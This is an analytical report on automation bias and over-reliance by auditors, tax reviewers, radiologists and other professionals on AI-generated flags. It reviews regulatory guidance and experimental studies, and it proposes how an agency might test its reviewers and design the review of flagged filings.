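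Auditors gave too much weight to evidence in the client's favour when their partner wanted less scepticism and they believed their tool was sophisticated. They did not do this when they believed the same tool was less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, their beliefs about the tool made no difference. The researchers suggest that a sophisticated tool leads auditors to expect a better evaluation if they reach the conclusion their supervisor prefers.

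The auditors relied on the tool's reputation rather than on a particular result, so an agreement rate would not reveal this form of over-reliance. Their behavior also goes against the idea that auditors are simply averse to machines, since they welcomed an impressive tool when it helped them reach a conclusion that would please the partner.

### What regulators warn of and what inspectors have found

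Regulators have worried about over-reliance for years. The clearest recent statement from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, is a speech by George Botic, then its acting chair, published by the PCAOB as *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch*. He gave it to a conference of accountants on 9 December 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the AICPA Conference* (2025), but he spoke for himself, not for the board.

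Botic said that AI can already analyse entire populations of transactions in some cases, which can greatly reduce the risk of missing an irregularity. But he said that it "may also threaten auditors' professional skepticism and judgment", and he warned against letting over-reliance on it jeopardise audit quality. A month earlier, in Accounting Today's *A fireside chat with the PCAOB's George Botic*, he had described what he called the automation paradox, in which people get worse at what they stop doing, so an auditor whose software does the core work may lose the judgement needed to question it. Technology dominance theory predicts a similar loss of skill.

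He cited an article on automation bias in the auditing of blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions, to support his concern about trusting technology too much. He also cited a study of people who wrote essays with a language model's help to support his concern about critical thinking. Both sources make the concerns plausible, but neither is about flagged items, so they don't show that auditors uphold wrong flags or miss what a model has not flagged.

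His remark about junior staff, who are often the only people at their firm to see an important document, may have been better founded. The experiments on aversion used seniors, managers and other experienced auditors. If novices defer to tools and their superiors resist them, as the theory predicts, the regulators and the experimenters could both be right about different people in the same firm. A junior who accepts a tool's clean result may never send the item to the manager who would have questioned it.

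In Britain, the FRC's guidance of March 2026 covers generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out several steps on its own. The FRC warns that automation bias could impair an auditor's decision about whether such a system should proceed. It also describes how an auditor can err even when the tool has made no mistake. For example, if a tool finds and summarises the leases in a contract, the auditor may mistake the result for a summary of the whole contract and not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. This closely resembles an omission error, but a more accurate tool would not have prevented it, because the auditor misunderstood what the tool was checking.

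In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Daniel Clark, who chairs an ICAEW technology board, complained that the guidance covers automation bias in only one paragraph, on page 35. He argued that auditors need training in how to challenge AI tools because the tools present their results confidently even when they are wrong.

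In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC, the British regulator, stated that the guidance was not a response to identified deficiencies in quality. This is limited reassurance because, according to the software vendor DataSnipper, an FRC official said inspections had not yet caught up with the use of AI. The official explained that inspections run about a year behind and that firms first used generative AI for office tasks. The FRC planned to review the use of generative AI at eight large firms later in 2026.

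In a 2024 Federal Register notice explaining new rules on technology-assisted analysis, the PCAOB reported that its oversight had found two kinds of breach. Some auditors had not properly evaluated whether the company's data was relevant and reliable before analysing it, which suggests too much trust in the analysis. Some had not properly evaluated certain items that the analysis had identified. This is at least compatible with too little trust, since an auditor who took every flag seriously would have looked into those items. The notice gives no count of either breach, so the inspection findings do not show which is more common.

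According to the same document, investors' representatives worried that auditors would rely too heavily on information produced by the company. But the board's own research found that some auditors were reluctant to use such tools at all, because they were unsure what the regulator would accept. The PCAOB's *Amendments related to certain aspects of designing and performing audit procedures* explains that the new rules specify what an auditor should consider when investigating the items that a test picks out. According to the SEC, the rules apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For most companies the first audit under them covers 2026, so inspectors have yet to report on whether the rules work.

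Overall inspection results have improved sharply. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that the share of EY's inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. Such an improvement would be surprising if over-reliance were ruining audits. But the explanation is EY's own, and the investment also paid for training and a reorganisation of the work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the year's improvement across the large firms remarkable, but its title questions the results. The rate could also fall if inspectors chose different audits or judged them less strictly. And inspectors reading a tidy file may not notice a misstatement that both the software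 and the auditor missed.

### Welcome and unwelcome results

The regulators mostly worry that auditors will stop looking when a tool reports nothing wrong. Most of the experiments instead tested how auditors respond when evidence from a tool or specialist goes against the client. An auditor who accepts reassuring results and resists unwelcome ones would fit both the regulators' concern and the experimental findings.

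Financial auditors already seem to treat human specialists this way. Commerford and Holman cite research in which auditors accepted specialists' conclusions without testing the assumptions behind them, and research in which auditors dismissed contrary evidence in specialists' work as irrelevant. An auditor who wants to finish could do both, accepting the specialist's conclusion when it supports the accounts and finding reasons to discount whatever does not. Commerford and colleagues' results suggest that auditors discount machines even more readily than human specialists.

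The same auditor can appear to defer to the tool or to distrust it, depending on the measure. Suppose the filings in the example caseload are sales entries, and an auditor accepts all 9,500 unflagged entries without a second look. She upholds 70 of the 140 correct flags and 30 of the 360 false ones. Her decisions match the tool's verdict in 9,600 of 10,000 cases (96%), which suggests deference, but she upholds only 100 of the 500 flags (20%), which suggests aversion. She lets through 130 of the 200 misstatements: 60 that the tool missed and 70 that it flagged.

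Telling an auditor to trust the flagging tool less might persuade her to open some unflagged entries, but it would also give her another reason to dismiss flags. Telling her to trust it more would have the opposite effects. Neither instruction would change her preference for the answer that lets her close the file.

That preference is inferred from separate studies, and no single experiment of this kind has yet demonstrated it. None of the experiments on AI advice, inherited tests or sophisticated tools varied whether the tool's result was welcome. A direct test would give auditors some results that support the client and some that do not, make some of each wrong, and attribute half to a person and half to a machine. If auditors also discounted the machine's reassuring results, the explanation would be general aversion, and the regulators' fear would be misplaced, at least for experienced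 staff. If they accepted reassuring results more readily from a machine than from a colleague, regulators would have evidence for that fear, which they now lack.

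## Judging whether a laboratory result applies to expert reviewers

Much of the laboratory evidence on over-reliance comes from students and paid volunteers. An agency that wants to use this evidence has to judge whether an official with fifteen years' experience would make the same mistakes, and whether she would make them in her regular work.

### What expertise could change

An expert's best protection against a wrong flag is her own reading of the filing. Suppose an experienced reviewer correctly clears 90% of sound filings when working alone, and a trainee clears 55%. Both then see a wrong flag on every one of these filings. If the experienced reviewer abandons 20% of her correct judgements and the trainee abandons 30% of his, she is right about 72% of the filings and he is right about roughly 39%.

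The expert resists the flags better than the novice does, but her accuracy falls by 18 percentage points and his by only 16.5, because she had more correct judgements to lose. Researchers who compare experts with novices by how far their accuracy falls can therefore miss a real protective effect of expertise. They can avoid this mistake by comparing harmful switch rates, the share of initially correct judgements that reviewers change to incorrect ones after seeing a flag.

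Experts may also know things that the model doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked. A reviewer who remembers that an adviser has just bought a competitor may likewise see at once why the adviser's filing looks odd. Unlike a student volunteer, she also has to sign her decision and may have to defend it years later.

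But long experience has drawbacks too. An official who has handled thousands of filings works quickly and by habit, and that habit can be upholding flags as easily as checking them. A heavy caseload gives her a reason to hurry. She may also be too sure that she would notice if the model were wrong.

Confidence can also lead experts to rely too little on AI. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, in effect counting some clues twice. Expertise may therefore reduce over-reliance in some cases and cause under-reliance in others.

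### Pilots, radiologists and teachers

Airline pilots have far more training than most people in these experiments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. According to the summary in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022), the pilots did not consider all the available information when they had an automated aid.

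Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Yet pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an agency shouldn't expect much from simply telling experienced reviewers that they are responsible for their decisions, since they probably know that already.

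The radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product offer a direct comparison by experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), divided the 27 of them into three groups, whose sizes and average experience come from Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication:

| Group | Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
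|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still got more than half the cases wrong. The most experienced group had only five readers, so its true average accuracy on these cases could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 57%. The eight extra months of experience between the two less experienced groups seem to have helped very little.

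An agency that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this, because if one suggestion in twenty were wrong, the least experienced group would be right 77% of the time and the most experienced 80%.

Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so some of the errors may have come from difficult images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study, published in July 2026, that addresses this problem. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten mammography readers judge the same cases twice, first unaided and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less.

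The tool's false alarms did not mislead readers, who correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly marked mammograms of healthy women unaided and 39% with the tool. With the tool, they therefore reported cancer less often in both kinds of case, by 32 percentage points where it had missed a cancer and by 18 where it had marked something harmless. Some of the 32-point drop may have come from a general reluctance to report cancer on the second reading rather than from the missing marks. As in the 2026 pathology study, a group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how much. The tool also displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about a mark that would otherwise have worried them.

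Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a much larger group of professionals, 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise that had already received a mark of 5 out of 10, and was told that either a colleague or an AI system had given it. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. For half the teachers, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

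When the mark was a harsh 5, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair one by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers, the error was 0.30 points larger under the AI label, an increase of 22% over the error under the colleague label. When the mark was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

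Even with the answer in front of them, these teachers left an average of 1.39 points, nearly half, of a colleague's three-point mistake uncorrected. They already had a strong tendency to leave an existing mark alone, and the machine label increased it modestly. An agency that replaced its model with human screeners might therefore remove only a small part of its reviewers' over-reliance.

A flag indicates suspicion, so it resembles the harsh mark more than the lenient one. If reviewers behave like the teachers, they will accept an unfair flag more readily from a machine than from a colleague. The comparison is loose, though, because a teacher can partly correct a mark, while a reviewer has to uphold or dismiss a flag.

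The effect of the machine label on harsh marks seemed concentrated among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because some of the estimates overlap. Still, the findings do not support the idea that reviewers who are comfortable with technology will supervise it better.

It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues think that teachers credited the machine with more ability when it was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' own ratings, which scored the human grader as more able in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

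### Experts and laypeople on the same task

Comparing pilots with students in a different simulator can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks differ too. Running the same experiment on experts and non-experts is better, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) did in the Netherlands for *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. In two survey experiments, with 605 and 904 citizens, they tested whether people were more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert when other evidence contradicted it. They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants.

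None of the three experiments found automation bias in this sense. The civil servants, like the citizens, did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the human expert.

However, the last experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials had relied on a discriminatory risk score. It therefore differed from the earlier experiments in both the participants' profession and its timing relative to the scandal. The scandal can't explain why the citizens showed no bias. But civil servants might ordinarily defer to algorithms more than citizens do, and the scandal might have temporarily made them too wary to show this tendency.

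Another result makes this more plausible. In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. Professional training could have had the same effect, and to separate the two, someone would have to repeat the experiment with civil servants now, or in a country that had no such scandal.

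Because the experiments compared machine advice with a human expert's, they show only that a machine label gave advice no extra authority, not how often officials follow bad advice. If civil servants followed bad advice 60% of the time from either source, this design would show no automation bias, even though an agency's reviewers would uphold most of the wrong flags.

A comparison of doctors with laypeople found no benefit from expertise. According to Digital Health Insights, Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country and her colleagues tested whether doctors would notice that an AI had misclassified how well patients would respond to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it. The doctors did not notice this, and their results closely matched those of laypeople in an earlier study.

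Medical knowledge probably helped little here, because catching the mistake meant comparing recovery rates. Similarly, knowing about partnerships helps a tax official judge a return, but not work out how often the model's flags are right.

Whether experts are doing their real job may matter as much as whether they are experts. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. They counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it had used paid online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had used people with medical knowledge, but on work that was not part of their job, such as labelling articles by topic. Three studies of experts doing a realistic version of their own work found much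 weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. (These groups add up to ten studies with bias instead of nine, so the count is approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias in other studies came from participants who had no reason to be careful. This seems likely for online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. It doesn't explain the mammography results, where specialists performed a task very close to their daily work and still did far worse when the AI was wrong. A count of studies also doesn't measure how large the effects were, and a study of a few busy specialists can easily miss a moderate effect.

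Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what has already happened. A reviewer of filings judges the past, but often without all the records she needs, so the difficulty of her task is probably somewhere between the two.

### What changes between the laboratory and the office

An experiment on the right people can still mislead if its conditions differ from those at work. In Chen's final set of 60 mammograms, 40 showed cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28. That high base rate gave readers good reason to keep looking for cancer. Reviewers of unflagged filings have much less reason to keep looking for problems, because fewer than one in a hundred of those filings contains a serious one. People also tend to trust an aid less when they see it fail nearly half the time. The high base rate and the AI's high error rate both suggest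 that omission errors would be more common at work than in this test.

Researchers who need wrong suggestions often pick cases that are hard for people as well as machines. People make more errors on such cases even without a suggestion, and the unaided readings in Chen's study help measure how many.

Most experiments have trivial stakes. The Greek teachers' answers affected no pupil's grade, and each teacher who completed the survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity. Real consequences may make reviewers more careful, but Albright's work on bail judges suggests that consequences can also make them defensive. Whether defensive reviewers uphold more false flags or dismiss more correct ones depends on which mistake the agency punishes.

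An experiment that tells people after every case whether they were right lets them learn how far to trust the aid. Reviewers get late and one-sided feedback, which will probably make them trust flags less than laboratory participants would.

Which decision takes longer matters more than how long a case takes overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so required extra effort. If an agency demands a written reason for dismissing a flag but not for upholding one, the same reluctance would lead reviewers to uphold mistaken flags (commission errors). Reviewers would instead lean towards dismissing flags if upholding one meant writing a long referral.

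Experiments usually leave out private information, because the researchers put everything relevant on the screen. Experts then can't use what they know about the firm or the industry, so the results may exaggerate how much they would defer to the algorithm at work. But what an official thinks she knows isn't always useful. For example, the officials in Dakar valued a house lower because its owner was retired, which the algorithm did not consider.

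People tend to take more care when they know they are being tested, and participants in a study of AI advice may guess that some of the advice will be wrong. Laboratory results could therefore understate over-reliance in ordinary work. Seeding test cases into reviewers' normal queue avoids this problem.

### Months of exposure and the loss of skill

Laboratory sessions are short. The students in Skitka's simulator completed eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each, a little over an hour in all. A reviewer may work with the same model for years, which is long enough to change how well she judges filings without it.

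The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had begun using AI to help them find tumours. Three months after the AI was introduced, their detection rate without it had fallen by about 6 percentage points. If they had previously found tumours in 30% of patients, a drop to 24% would mean finding them in a fifth fewer patients.

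This result is more a warning than a measurement of what would happen elsewhere. Comparing doctors before and after a new tool arrives can't rule out other causes, such as busier clinics or a different mix of patients. Finding a tumour on a moving image is also a perceptual skill that doctors use many times a day, while judging a tax return relies more on knowledge and reasoning, which may fade more slowly.

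There is some evidence from accounting that relying on software can erode people's knowledge and skill, though much of it concerns older software that followed rules written by experts. Bauer and colleagues cite one study in which long-term use of audit support systems reduced employees' knowledge, and a qualitative study in which it reduced auditors' practical skill. They also cite a case study of a company that used software to account for its fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Its accountants gradually lost the ability to do this work themselves, and nobody noticed until they lost access to the software. Such losses aren't inevitable, since other studies found none, or found that people learned different things instead.

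New reviewers, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. Bauer and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people solved logic puzzles for money. One group had predictions from a machine learning model for the first half, and then the researchers withdrew them without warning. Another group worked without predictions throughout. The people who had relied on the model learned less, and the more blindly they had trusted it, the further their performance dropped.

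Puzzles are very different from securities filings, and Bauer and colleagues deliberately chose a task at which nobody had experience. But a trainee who has only seen filings with flags attached similarly lacks experience of judging them unaided. Machine learning models are also especially likely to need withdrawing when circumstances change, for example after a new tax law. The agency would then need people who could judge returns unaided, both to keep the work going and to make the decisions used to retrain the model.

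Loss of skill can make a reviewer's reliance on flags look more appropriate than it is for the agency. As her own reading becomes less accurate, she is right to give the flag more weight. A test that compares her with an ideal reviewer of the same ability might therefore find nothing wrong, even though she catches fewer problems than she did two years ago. To notice the decline, the agency has to track how well she judges filings without seeing the flags.

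### Carrying one result into the office

An agency can still learn from a laboratory result if it lists how its own office differs from the laboratory, judges whether each difference would raise or lower the result, and estimates a range for its reviewers wide enough to allow for these differences. It can then narrow the range with a small test in that office.

The students in Skitka's study followed 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations. The agency in the example caseload wants to know how many of its 360 false flags its reviewers will uphold. Applying the students' rate directly would give 234.

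| What differs | Students | Reviewers | Effect on the share of wrong cues accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate and the aid's record | About 94% of recommendations right | 28% of flags right | Lower |
| Stakes | None beyond the experiment | Needless examinations, or blame for a missed fraud | Either way |
| Feedback | None after practice | Late, and mostly about false flags | Lower |
| Time per case | About ten seconds, while steering | An hour or more, but checks may take days | Either way |
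| Private information | None | Knowledge of firms and their business | Lower |
| Awareness of being tested | Yes | Usually none | Higher |
| Exposure | About an hour | Months or years | Either way |

More of the differences lower the figure than raise it, but their number doesn't show by how much. Results from settings closer to the office help estimate that. In Dixon and colleagues' study, students who used the false-alarm-prone aid, whose alarms were right 56% of the time, accepted 35% of its false alarms. Goddard and colleagues' pooled estimate for clinicians suggests a lower figure, about 25% if reviewers would wrongly find fault with 20% of these sound filings without a flag.

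The true figure could be lower still if reviewers have stopped trusting flags and dismiss most of them without checking them. It could also be as high as the students' 65%, because slow checks and long habit might cancel out the effect of the flags' poor record. A range of 10% to 65%, or 36 to 234 commission errors, seems reasonable. These limits are a judgement, and another analyst might set them differently.

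A range this wide is of little use for planning, so the agency runs a test. It picks 28 filings that the model has flagged and whose correct answers it already knows. Twenty are sound and eight contain a serious problem, so the flags are right about as often as in the real caseload. Ten reviewers judge all 28. Five see the flag on half of the sound filings and half of the bad ones, and the other five see it on the rest. The agency spreads the filings among unflagged ones in the ordinary queue over two months. If each review takes an hour, the test takes 280 hours of reviewers' time.

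Suppose the results are these:

| | Upheld with the flag visible | Upheld with the flag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sound filings | 33 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Filings with a serious problem | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Reviewers upheld 33% of the false flags they saw. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 25% and 43%, so the agency can expect roughly 90 to 155 commission errors instead of 36 to 234. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the same ten people made all the decisions about the same few filings.

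Reviewers would probably have made some of these errors without the flag, since they also made them on 20% of the sound filings when they couldn't see it. The error rate was 13 percentage points higher when they could see it, which would amount to 47 extra commission errors in the caseload. The margin of error is 12 points either way, so the flag's effect could be as small as 1 point or as large as 25.

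Reviewers also made the opposite error on the bad filings, dismissing a quarter of the correct flags, equivalent to 35 of the 140 in the caseload. They would probably have missed more without the flags, since seeing a flag raised the share they referred by 20 percentage points, or 28 real problems. On these estimates, seeing the flags leads to 28 more good referrals and 47 more bad ones. That is worthwhile if missing a serious problem does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a needless examination.

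The test can also settle practical questions, such as whether an agency has enough examiners. If reviewers uphold about 105 correct flags and 119 false ones, they will send 224 cases to the examiners. An agency with enough examiners for 250 cases could probably manage, though it would be slightly short at the top of the range. Had it relied on the students' figure, it would have expected 339 cases and might have abandoned the model or raised its threshold unnecessarily.

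If the agency also wants to know whether reviewers object to the new model in particular, it can compare how they respond to the model and to a tool they already use. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, designed such a comparison for 372 Danish family doctors, who judged invented cases of suspected urinary infection before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some doctors read that the signal was an AI prediction and others that it came from a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy in both cases. A tax authority could present some flags as coming from the model and others as coming from its old rule-based screen.

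A single test shows only how reviewers behave at the time. A test soon after a public scandal over an algorithm may find them unusually wary, and a test in the month the model arrives is too early to detect any loss of skill. Bengio and colleagues mention periodic "reliance drills" to monitor staff for over-reliance. Repeating the test every six months with new filings would serve this purpose, and results on the filings whose flags were hidden would show whether reviewers were getting worse at judging cases on their own.

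## Designing the review so that flags are weighed and not merely followed

The ten reviewers in the test above made both kinds of error, so telling them to trust the model more or to trust it less would not be enough. The agency has to change which filings they receive, what they know when they judge each filing, and what happens afterwards.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold puts more real problems in front of reviewers but leaves less time for each filing. Suppose the agency in the example caseload has 500 hours of reviewers' time, and reviewers recognise fewer problems when they hurry:

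| Filings flagged | Real problems among them | Precision | Time per filing | Share of problems recognised | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 40% | 2 hours | 80% | 80 |
| 500 | 140 | 28% | 1 hour | 75% | 105 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | 30 minutes | 55% | 91 |

Doubling the number of flags would add 25 real problems to the cases under review, but reviewers would find 14 fewer than before. The recognition rates behind these figures are invented, but an agency can measure its own by giving reviewers seeded cases with different time limits.

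The threshold also affects how carefully reviewers check flags. Too many false flags can teach them to dismiss flags on sight, while very accurate flags can lead them to check less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a formal model in which people make less effort as an AI improves, so that a very good AI can produce worse joint results than a mediocre one. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. An agency should therefore test its reviewers again after it improves a model. The finding doesn't justify degrading a model on purpose, since better flags also spare honest firms needless scrutiny.

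A single threshold treats all filings alike, although reviewers know more about some than others. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at an American car parts chain that let staff adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm. It reports that this raised profits by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains for products with high margins and little past data. By analogy, an agency could lower its threshold for new advisers, for whom the model has little data, and raise it for long-established ones.

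Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their radiology experiment that, unless radiologists stop misusing the AI's predictions, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or to an unaided radiologist than to a radiologist using the AI. For a regulator, this could mean letting the model choose which filings reviewers read and then hiding its scores from them.

### Whether the reviewer judges before seeing the flag

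A reviewer who writes down her own view of a filing before seeing the model's answer will notice if the answer changes her mind. This step is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so reviewers may try to get round such a step, for example by typing a token first answer.

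The reviewer's first judgement is independent only if the flag is hidden. Reviewers must be able to revise that judgement after seeing the flag, because seeing the flags adds about 28 good referrals in the example caseload. Reconsidering 500 flagged filings at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours.

Deciding first can also produce under-reliance. A reviewer who has already answered "sound" may defend that answer against a correct flag, especially if her manager can see how often she changes her mind. The agency should tell her that it expects revisions and will not count them against her.

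Another danger is that the reviewer will simply average her own estimate with the model's. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to take the same weighted average whether or not they have useful private information. Participants therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had information it lacked, and not closely enough when they had nothing to add. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. A reviewer's screen could include a line stating that the model used the adviser's filing and past examinations but not complaints or press reports. If a complaint worries her, she then knows that she has evidence the model did not use.

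### What explanation comes with the flag

An explanation can help a reviewer find the model's mistake or make a mistaken flag more convincing. Two field experiments in lending are the best evidence on which happens when professionals do their usual work.

In Wang and colleagues' *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not, which gave four conditions. In all four, evaluators with the algorithm made better decisions than evaluators alone or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain varied.

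Disagreement with the algorithm had a large effect on that gain. Co-author Tian Lu explained in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its errors, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective without substantially increasing how often they disagreed. The overrides reduced wrongful rejections of good borrowers and did not significantly increase approvals of bad ones. Wrongly rejecting a good borrower is like referring a sound filing, so the gain was mainly a reduction in commission errors.

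Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm at the right times when its output seemed contradictory. Lu describes cases in which the factors it highlighted looked inconsistent. A tax official might similarly notice that a model has rated a firm as high-risk while listing its long record of clean audits among the main reasons. When evaluators merely made decisions differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more, but their results did not improve.

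The experiment varied what evaluators could see, and none of its four conditions included an instruction to be critical. But ASU News introduces it as showing that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations. Lu says the mechanism was sensitivity to inconsistency, not scepticism towards AI. A manager who read the headline and told staff to challenge the model more often could end up with the excessive disagreement that made decisions worse.

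The second experiment, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), took place at a large Asian microloan company and also varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw explanations. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone and narrowed gender gaps. Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider a case, because a feature in the explanation reminded them of others they had overlooked.

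The two studies share an author and much of their design, so they are not fully independent. They disagree about whether people add value without an explanation, but both suggest that an explanation helps most when the reviewer has other information to compare it with. An agency that shows a reviewer only the flag and three reasons for it gives her no information that could contradict them.

Explanations increase over-reliance when they sound plausible but can't be checked. This can look like success, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, because people also follow more of the good advice. If the reason given for a flag is "stated assets are three times the custodian's figure", the reviewer can open the custodian's report and dismiss the flag if the model has misread thousands as millions. If the reason is "unusual tone in the risk section", she can confirm that the tone is unusual, which she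 already knew from the flag, but she can't tell whether it indicates misconduct.

A true explanation can also mislead. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors saw a model's assessment of each newly registered jobseeker's risk and then kept it or replaced it with their own. Some also saw the six features that contributed most to the assessment. The researchers concluded that explanations can introduce human biases and make people more confident about some options than others, regardless of the model's accuracy. A reviewer who sees "offshore subsidiary" among the reasons for a flag may give that feature full weight again, although the model has already counted it.

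Making explanations optional does not solve this, because people may avoid the ones they need. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI that predicted default. They overrode the AI more when explanations showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know whether the AI discriminated. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations that complemented their own information and would have made them more accurate. An agency that rewards quick or profitable decisions should therefore show the explanation by default.

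*Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) describes two tools at the European Central Bank with explanations that reviewers can act on. One flags records in a securities database, ranks them and names the field most likely to be wrong. It can also show the smallest realistic change that would remove the flag, and its designers excluded useless suggestions, such as changing the country where a security was issued. The other flags odd values in banks' supervisory reports and gives the range in which the model would have expected each value. Supervisors raised several of the flagged values with the banks, which led to the discovery and correction of misreported data. The user study was small and covered selected cases, and it did not test whether the explanations made staff more likely to pursue false flags.

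Explanations also have technical drawbacks. Mougan and colleagues copied the securities model with a simple decision tree, which is easier to understand. Precision fell from 80.5% to 74.1%, or 64 more false flags in every 1,000 flags, while recall barely changed. They also warn that retraining a model can change its explanation for the same record. A reviewer who compares this year's explanation with last year's may therefore mistake a change in the model for a change in the firm.

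### How unflagged filings enter the pile

A random sample of unflagged filings gives reviewers practice at judging filings without a prompt, besides revealing what the model missed and making masked flags possible. Random selection also lets an agency measure what reviewers add to the model. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which allows staff to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and found that those selected ended up with significantly higher interest rates. Staff adjustments predicted later defaults beyond what the algorithm had predicted, so reviewers had noticed real risks that it missed. An agency could run the same comparison on its unflagged filings if it followed their outcomes for long enough.

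Reading a random sample of unflagged filings lets the agency estimate how many problems the model misses overall, but it finds few problems. Reading only the suspicious-looking filings, such as those that scored just below the threshold, would find more problems per hour, but the results couldn't be used for that estimate. The agency can do both if it keeps the two samples separate.

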